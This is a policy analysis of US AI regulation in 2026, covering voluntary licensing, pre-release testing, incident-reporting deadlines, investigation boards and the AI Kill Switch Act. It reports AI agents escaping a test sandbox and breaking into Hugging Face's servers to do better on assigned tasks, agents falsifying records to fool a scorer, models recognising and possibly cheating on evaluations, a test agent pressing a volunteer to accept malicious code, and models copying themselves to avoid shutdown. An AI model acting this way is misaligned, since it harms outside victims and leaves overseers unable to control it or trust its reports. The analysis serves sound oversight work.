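| Sanders–Casar | Systems that match or exceed people | A new federal agency | Destruction of any superintelligent system |

### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

The federal government already reviews some models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier. Developers could then volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

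Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Lee (2026) states the conclusion in the title, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and commentators with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), calls the order an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Their argument is persuasive as a description of June,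 because a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market can hardly treat the next request as optional.

A proper licensing system would have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a developer must do to satisfy it. Five Democratic senators complained that month that its standards were opaque. The legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need a statute, either an existing one, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one.

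Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, including over what its models may output. Any licensing law would create some of this leverage. Written reasons for decisions and quick access to a court would limit it, but the present arrangement provides neither. A legislature could still reuse the benchmarks, since any law based on models' abilities will need a way to measure them.

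### What a test before release can miss

A test covers the model as it was on the day of the test, but deployers then connect tools, write instructions and sometimes fine-tune it. If a customer can choose whether to connect each of ten tools, there are 1,024 possible combinations, even before counting different instructions, and no tester will try them all. A test of the model behind MJ Rathbun would not have included its operator's "scientific programming God" file, and a test of the bakery's model would not reveal the agent's spending limit.

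The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by calling for a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way. This covers the developer's changes but generally not deployers' changes. Warner's bill covers models that someone could modify to be dangerous, which gives testers a reason to try fine-tuning them.

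Testers can cover more situations by running the model in popular agent software, with common tools and some carelessly written instructions. They should give the results to deployers, who still have to test the finished product. A pass before release is good evidence of what a model can do, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in a particular business. The law should therefore forbid companies from advertising a pass as proof that a product is safe.

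Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test could cheat on it, though it won't necessarily. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with ordinary software that detected a test and reduced its diesel cars' pollution until the test was over.

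Measurements taken on the road helped regulators expose Volkswagen, and AI regulators can similarly examine records of real use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, though it doesn't define them. Testers could build their exercises from real tasks and keep the details secret until the test begins. They should also be cautious about good results, particularly when the possibility of a test appears in a model's written reasoning.

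### Checking models during development

Requiring tests and audits before release would not have prevented the incidents of July 2026, which happened while companies were still testing their models. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the attacking. Warner's 21 days are counted back from a model's release, and the Hawley–Blumenthal ban applies only when a developer provides access to a model outside its own custody. A developer could therefore run such a model internally for a year without breaking either rule.

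Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and co-wrote the study of test recognition, addressed this gap at the Senate hearing on 30 September. He recommended requiring evaluations, embedded in the company, during development and internal use, Roll Call reported. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write down as they work. Investigators used such records to help reconstruct the July attack, although Anthropic's experience shows they are an unreliable guide to what a model believes.

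The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed auditors to cover internal use and large developers to send the government a summary of the risks, normally every three months. Even quarterly reports may be too slow, since only about six weeks passed between the first warnings inside OpenAI in late May and the main attack on 11 July. An evaluator working on site might have heard about the forbidden internet access in time to ask why the tests were continuing.

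Amodei wants such evaluators to have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators can't do much if the company can dismiss them or forbid them to speak, so a law should let them report directly to a regulator and protect them when they do. It should also require that they be rotated, as American bank regulators rotate the examiners they station in large banks, because evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years tend to become their friends.

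California may try this first. A bill there would place independent auditors inside AI labs, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Another, SB 27, would make developers wait before using new models for AI research and limit the computing power they devote to that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27 but admits that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have seemed too great. The bills date from December 2026 and may change substantially.

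Requiring more tests will also create more chances for a test to go wrong, as tests by AISI and Anthropic did in 2026. Any law that requires dangerous tests should therefore hold government agencies and private testers to the same containment rules as developers.

### Cost, secrecy and competition

Developers' first objection is delay. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. A 21-day test would take up nearly half of that gap, but the developer can work on its next model while the agency tests the last one, so each release would come up to three weeks later without releases becoming less frequent. Amodei's wait would slow developers much more, because it would deliberately hold up the development work itself.

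The testing agency also has to keep up with releases. If five laboratories each released a model every 49 days, it would receive about 37 models a year and usually be testing two at once. A well-staffed agency could manage that, but a small office could not. OpenAI has proposed letting developers release a model if the government misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would then bind developers only as far as the agency's capacity allowed. If the law instead blocked release until the tests were finished, an understaffed agency could keep a harmless model off the market for months. A fair compromise would be a fixed deadline with one short extension, for which the agency would have to give written reasons.

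Giving testers access to AI models creates a security risk. Under Warner's bill, the NSA could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an extraordinary target for spies. The agency has lost dangerous software before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret. Testers could avoid most copying by working on the developer's machines. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require compliance auditors to work on site and restrict their notes, but a developer could use such restrictions to obstruct an audit. For the licensed auditors, the bill requires any security rules to be narrow, and the auditor must report every important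 limit on access.

Small companies fear that only the largest can afford these requirements. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its yearly audit applies only to developers that have spent $1 billion. Warner's bill has no such exemption, so a university laboratory with a sufficiently dangerous model would have to comply. It is right to require the laboratory to submit to a 21-day test, which the government would carry out, but harder to justify requiring a permanent team of evaluators.

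The objection is stronger against Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would slow the leader first, which counts in the plan's favour. But the effect depends on what "much stronger" means, and a company that helps choose the measure can favour one that suits its own next model. A regulator should set the measure, with advice from people who don't work for the laboratories.

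## Reporting and investigating incidents

Testing before release won't catch every failure, so governments also need to hear about the ones it misses. In 2026 they mostly learned about them from what companies chose to publish. A reporting rule has to settle what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. It also has to settle what evidence the company must keep and how much the public can see.

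### Harm, near misses and escapes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub that would start with these two definitions. The blog post about Scott Shambaugh was an incident because it damaged his reputation. When one of AISI's test agents pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, it was a near miss because the volunteer prevented the harm by refusing.

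The damage done by an escape from a test environment is a poor guide to whether a regulator should hear about it. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access that did no known damage, but the July break-in followed.

The state laws nevertheless define incidents mostly by the harm they cause. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm on a catastrophic scale, such as $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater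 risk of catastrophe.

Under these definitions, a developer whose best model was stolen by foreign spies would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the four categories but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, which is a large improvement.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, goes furthest on near misses. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to report cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something other than their own safeguards, such as a third party's conduct. The volunteer's refusal is an example of such conduct, although the bill covers only cases that also involve a serious risk to national security or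 public safety.

### Who reports, and to whom

These duties fall almost entirely on developers. Laws in California and New York cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, though New York can fine only the large ones for failing to report. Neither these laws nor the three federal bills discussed here would cover Irregular, which built the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases. A testing firm may be the first to see that a sandbox was open, so a law should require it to tell the developer and the regulator within a day.

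A lighter system makes more sense for ordinary deployers. If a bookkeeping agent pays a swindler, the software firm should warn the model's developer, who can alert other customers. Senators Warner and Tillis proposed in 2024 to extend two federal databases of software flaws to AI. Warner's 2026 package includes a voluntary reporting system, and more than 120 organisations have backed an industry framework for agent incidents. Voluntary schemes can give thousands of small businesses a common form and vocabulary. But companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part, so reporting serious incidents must be compulsory.

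Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The AI Kill Switch Act would send reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and the other two bills would send them to the Commerce Department. One incident could therefore have to be reported to four agencies, unless the states use their power to accept an equivalent federal rule.

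None of the five reporting duties requires anyone to tell the victim. This is a serious omission because a company that hasn't noticed a break-in, as two of Anthropic's victims hadn't, won't know to change its stolen passwords. Developers should have to contact a victim within 24 hours of identifying it.

### The deadlines

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents, but legislative leaders got it cut to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, while New York's can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

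| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Would the July break-in have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Discovery | 15 days | Doubtful |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Awareness | 15 days | Unclear |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Probably |
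| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Probably |

Both states and the FRONTIER Act also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines by type of harm, allowing two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. One reason to require faster reports of breaches than of deaths is that a breach can spread while the company drafts its report.

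Whether the July case counts as an incident under the state definitions depends on the deception clause, because nobody was injured and the known damage was far from catastrophic. Some agents falsified their records, but OpenAI could reply that the agents did so mostly to fool an automatic scorer and that none of this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The Kill Switch Act doesn't make clear whether its emergency power would cover a repeat of the incident in which AI agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The bill excludes structured testing, so Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. But the version before the U.S. House of Representatives excludes red-teaming only in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so the exclusion might still apply. Congress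 could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system reaches a computer or network its testers had not authorised.

Moran's bill has a narrower exclusion, which exempts behaviour only if it comes solely from a test designed to provoke it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking inside a sandbox, not an escape from it. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the escape as loss of control, a term the bill should define.

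### The July break-in as a timeline

The deadlines below assume that each rule was in force and covered the attack. They run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned what its agents had done.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice forbidden internet access | |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing whose agents they were | |
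| 19 July | OpenAI finds the attack on its own package service | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two attacks | |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| 23 July | | New York; FRONTIER Act |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 4 August | | California; AI Kill Switch Act |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish technical reports | |

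The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face, as Fortune reported. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was itself affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that it was investigating the same incident.

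OpenAI's announcement the next day came before every deadline in the table, so none of them would have informed the public sooner. Almost all of the delay came before 20 July, while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Starting the reporting period earlier could therefore have made more difference than shortening it. If the rules had covered escapes that caused no harm, and the period had started once the company had reason to believe one had happened, OpenAI might have had to report the signs from late May by early June. A regulator could then have insisted on a secure sandbox a month before the attack.

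Short reporting deadlines still matter for companies that are less willing to disclose incidents. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to disclose the incident, even though its agents had also used accounts on four other services.

A fast first report will contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected the length it had given for the attack and, on 30 July, its account of which third parties were involved. Anthropic's July report left out the deletion of a victim's records. The law should therefore accept an incomplete first report but require corrections. California and New York let a developer file an amended report but don't require one, while Moran's bill requires further reports as important information emerges.

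### Keeping the evidence

New York and California require developers to report the date of an incident, why it qualifies, briefly what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. Their reporting rules don't require developers to preserve the evidence. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how it ran), but only after the government issues an emergency order. By then the company may have deleted or overwritten some of them.

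Developers should be required to preserve evidence as soon as they suspect an incident. This should include the exact version of the model, its instructions and transcripts, the network records, a copy of the test environment, and the staff's alarms and messages. When OpenAI's package service failed on 4 July, this rule would have required the company to copy the damaged service before rebuilding it.

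Keeping a model's weights lets investigators reproduce an incident. Anthropic revised its explanation after re-running its models, which nobody could have done with transcripts alone. The weights are easy to store, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told senators on 30 September that developers should have to disclose incident logs to third parties, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Outside review would make it harder for a company to give a one-sided account of an incident. But the logs of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords and private data, so only vetted investigators should have access.

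### What the public sees

California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. Legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The public instead gets an anonymised yearly summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries will start a year later.

Anonymity works when thousands of hospitals report to one agency. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a summary detailed enough to be useful would reveal who was involved. If OpenAI did file a report in California about the July incident, the summary may not make that clear.

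A better rule would require the regulator to publish a one-page notice within 60 days that names the developer and the model, explains what happened, and lists what the developer has changed. The regulator should also have to decide within a fixed time whether to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what consequences California's reports will have.

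### Questions from Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask exactly how their systems had escaped containment. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI, which Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led, and 22 on the one to Anthropic. The members also asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether the models had evaded its safety controls, and asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since.

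Later publications answered some of this. OpenAI's August report explained how the agents got out and when its alarms went off, and Anthropic set out new requirements for its outside testers. The answers are weakest on OpenAI's monitoring. Stanciuc cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems were off during earlier OpenAI tests, and METR's inquiry did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate. Members of Congress who write on their own behalf can't compel a company to reply. That normally takes a committee subpoena, and in August Republicans controlled the committees.

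### An investigation board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent body to investigate AI incidents. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. The FBI can compel evidence, but it looks for crimes. The government's AI testers at NIST have technical skill but rely on companies to cooperate.

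Arnold and Llerena model their proposed AI board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and hire outside experts, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it. The AI board would have similar powers, with limits. It would open investigations based on clear criteria, and each investigation would cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once.

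The NTSB has two other features worth copying. It does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises airlines. And American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent.

The United States has tried something like this for computer security. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft's security. But it had no subpoena power, some of its members worked for technology companies, and the department dismissed all the members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. An AI board would therefore need a statute, its own staff and members whom a new administration can't remove at will.

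An investigation board would also have to be selective, because METR has documented dozens of lesser-known incidents. The board could open a preliminary inquiry when an AI enters an outsider's systems or someone is seriously injured, and reserve full investigations for the cases from which other developers are most likely to learn. METR's work shows that capable investigators exist, but a board could have set the scope of its own inquiry instead of leaving that to OpenAI.

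### Reducing the side effects

Incident reports can help attackers if they reveal a flaw before it is repaired. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, which others could have exploited if it had been described publicly right away. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days for a repair. A reporting law could similarly require immediate notice to the victim and the regulator, but keep the technical details secret until the flaw is repaired or a fixed date passes. Because attackers would have reason to steal those details, the regulator should store them securely and collect no more than it needs.

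A more serious problem is that companies may look less closely for incidents. Anthropic searched its old test runs, but if the reporting deadline runs from discovery and every report risks a fine, a developer can avoid trouble by not doing so. To address this, Moran's bill bars the use of reports as evidence against the developer, which remains liable if someone proves the facts independently. The bill also bars governments from using the reports to regulate the developer, except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety or to enforce the reporting duty itself. This second restriction goes too far, because a regulator that learns of a careless practice should be able to forbid it.

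NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in aviation, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for prompt reports and protect the report but not the underlying logs. It should also require a minimum level of monitoring and count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. Outside testers also need protection from retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI says SB 53 doesn't give them.

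A broad reporting rule could also produce too many reports. If 1% of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched had broken some minor rule, a law requiring a report for each would have produced 1,410 reports from one review. Parts of Moran's bill could cause this problem because they make certain abilities reportable in themselves, including the ability to greatly speed up AI research or aid major cyberattacks. The strongest models of late 2026 arguably have both, so developers might have to report nearly every new top model. Developers should instead cover those abilities in the risk assessment before release.

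Developers should have to report an incident urgently only when a system has injured someone, reached an outsider's computers or escaped its developer's control. They could count rule-breaking that was contained by type and send the totals every three months, along with the summaries of internal risk that large developers must already send California. Failures with a common cause should need only one report. For example, a regulator would have learned nothing extra from separate reports on each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

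## Ordering a shutdown

A prompt report of an incident does little good if nobody can stop the AI system involved. American law does not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require that, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

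By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it as a member of the new majority's leadership, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

### Which models and companies

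The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to California's threshold of 10²⁶. But the amount of computing that $100 million buys changes with the price of chips. If prices fell by a third, the bill would no longer cover a model that had cost $120 million to train, because the same computing would now cost $80 million, even though the model would be no safer than before.

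A company is covered if it operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through an API or another hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If the revenue test counts each model separately, it would exempt the newest models, which regulators know least about. A model released in January 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so it would be exempt until January 2028. Congress could avoid this by counting a company's revenue from all its AI models.

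The test can also cover a deployer, such as a software firm that earns $500 million from an agent built on another company's model. That firm can disconnect its product from the model but can't stop the model itself, so the bill should make clear that disconnecting is enough.

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger and that the bill gives too much discretion to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would do the work. CISA would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking account of a model's abilities and the burden on small businesses. It could therefore add a cheap but dangerous model, but only by using the discretion the piece objects to.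 Requiring CISA to publish the test results behind each addition would limit that discretion without freezing the thresholds.

### Four kinds of incident

DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds and excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The last column shows whether the July attack would have qualified without that exclusion.

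| Covered incident | Minimum harm | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None | Probably not; no such instruction is known |
| Conduct the developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No, judging by the known damage |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | Arguable; some agents falsified records, mostly to fool a scorer |
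| Loss of control | None | Arguable; the agents used forbidden means towards an assigned goal |

The bill defines loss of control as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

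This definition is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. If a swindler uses an invoice to trick the bakery's bookkeeping agent into paying the wrong account, the agent is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the definition would let one stolen payment give DHS power over a model that a billion people might use, though any order would have to be proportionate. But the definition might not cover an agent that breaks into a company to complete a task it was properly given, because only the means were unintended.

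The bill also gives DHS no power to order a shutdown before an incident. If a developer found that a model on sale could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, DHS could not act under this bill until an incident occurred. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which applies to an imminent catastrophic risk, would suit that case better.

### Slowing a model before stopping it

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain four technical abilities. The company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky, and shut down the whole system.

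CISA would have to consider adding milder measures for when there is credible evidence of risk. The developer might slow the model down, let fewer people use it or give it less computing power. It might also disable one ability, suspend the model, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. If criminals were using a model to break into hospital computers, for example, the developer could turn off its ability to run code but still let it answer questions.

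These milder measures are the most useful part of the bill, but CISA only has to consider them. The clause on emergency orders refers to the four basic abilities, although the words "may include" leave room for others. Congress should state that DHS can order any of the milder measures, and that DHS must explain why they won't work before it orders a full shutdown.

The timetable is also odd, because companies would have to build the shutdown mechanism before the government had told them how to build it well. CISA's binding rules are due after 90 days, but its voluntary standards for shutting down a system safely aren't due until 180 days.

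### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. Once ordered, the company would have to act as soon as practicable, tell operators and users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises. The homeland security secretary would also have to explain the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

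A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

That last rule is sensible, since otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running for a week just by filing a petition. But the official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, and the order has no expiry date. The court could probably suspend the order while hearing the case, but the bill doesn't require the court to act quickly.

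American law already has a model for urgent orders in the temporary restraining order. When a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. A shutdown order could also expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, so the government would have to present its evidence while the facts were fresh.

### Whether the fines are large enough

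A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

A firm that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the higher fine of $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue and the lower one about 1.5%. If an order stopped all its sales, obeying would cost the firm $137 million a day in lost revenue, while defying the order would cost at most $20 million. A firm that just met the $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, and the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The maximum fine is therefore weakest against the companies with the most customers. A fine of at least the model's full daily revenue would make defiance unprofitable for firms of any size.

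Besides fines, a company could face a lawsuit from the attorney general at DHS's request. If it ignored a court order, it would risk being held in contempt, which executives are likely to fear more than a fine.

However, the bill excuses a "technical defect" that causes a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That grace period makes sense for a faulty reporting form but not for a shutdown mechanism that fails in an emergency, so the bill should exclude emergency orders from it.

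### Would the bill have covered its own examples?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say their bill addresses the problems caused by two events, the attack on Hugging Face in July and the government's action against two Anthropic models in June. The bill's text doesn't clearly cover either event.

OpenAI could argue that the whole July attack was part of a test. The agents were working on assigned exercises and attacked Hugging Face to do better on them. The bill excludes red-teaming in a controlled environment and "other structured testing". The second phrase adds something only if it covers tests that don't meet the definition of red-teaming, such as tests whose environment turned out not to be controlled. CyberScoop also reads the exclusion this way, and objects that it leaves out the incidents that prompted the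 bill.

DHS could reply that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test, so whatever happened on its servers happened outside one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports this argument by acknowledging that the agents moved "beyond the intended boundaries". The purpose of the exclusion also supports it. The exclusion lets developers provoke dangerous behaviour without causing a federal emergency each time, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour reaches somebody else's computers.

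The second reading is better policy, but the first fits the wording at least as well. A company ordered to shut down its main product would certainly raise the first reading in court, and an emergency law shouldn't depend on the outcome.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. The bill applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns money from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, the research model isn't covered. But the bill also requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". OpenAI might therefore qualify because of the models it sells, and then have to be able to stop every model it owns above the $100 million threshold. The sponsors' statement doesn't settle the question, because it cites the July attack but describes the bill as dealing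 with "deployed" models.

CISA could bring unreleased models in by rule. It couldn't repair the testing exclusion, though Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would decide which incidents the law covers. Under the text, the agency can update only the definitions of companies and technology. Congress would have to fix the rest, perhaps with wording like this:

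- The exclusion for testing ends when a system, without permission, enters a computer or account outside the test or deceives a person outside it.
- Covered technology includes any system above the computing threshold that a covered company trains or runs, whether or not the company offers it to anyone.
- Loss of control includes pursuing an intended goal by breaking into other systems or by evading the developer's controls.

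The first clause deliberately covers fewer incidents than a good reporting rule would. If a test agent only reaches a public web page, the regulator should hear about the leak in its sandbox, but an emergency order is unnecessary. But the clause would cover the AISI test agent that tried to deceive a volunteer.

In the June case, the government was worried about a weakness in one model's safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a model escaping control, so DHS would have had no covered incident to base an order on.

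### How quickly a developer can stop a model

OpenAI has built a system for its research computers that shows what is technically possible. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains that each research job needs permission before the model can produce more output. To stop a job, the monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next request for permission fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store recent permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI wants to eliminate.

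Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models. OpenAI told Phoenix's readers less about its public services, which it says run on more centralised systems and have their own emergency procedures. A company of OpenAI's size could therefore probably meet a legal duty to be able to stop a model within a few minutes.

The 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to act. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's targets for the earlier steps. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Together, the two steps can take an hour, about 100 times as long as the halt itself. In July, OpenAI's alarm came six days after the attack on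 Hugging Face had ended.

A law should require companies to monitor their models and practise stopping them, with a regulator timing the whole process from the first suspicious act. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### What a shutdown can't reach

Stopping a model prevents it from issuing new commands, but programs it has already installed on other computers keep running. A shutdown order should therefore also require the developer to help victims find and remove those programs.

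When a model also runs on other companies' clouds, as Anthropic's models do, the developer needs a way to stop those copies too. The law could require the developer's contracts with cloud companies to provide one, and let DHS order a cloud company directly to shut the model down.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls such models "a difficult problem" and acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect them. He suggests that they might later become part of an alert system. If a model's publisher also sold access through its own servers, an order could stop those servers, but customers who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

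A stolen copy of a closed model would be just as hard to stop. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down. If one succeeded, its developer could not stop that copy by turning off the company's own machines. The bill is right to count a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, but DHS would have to act before the model copied them elsewhere.

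### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

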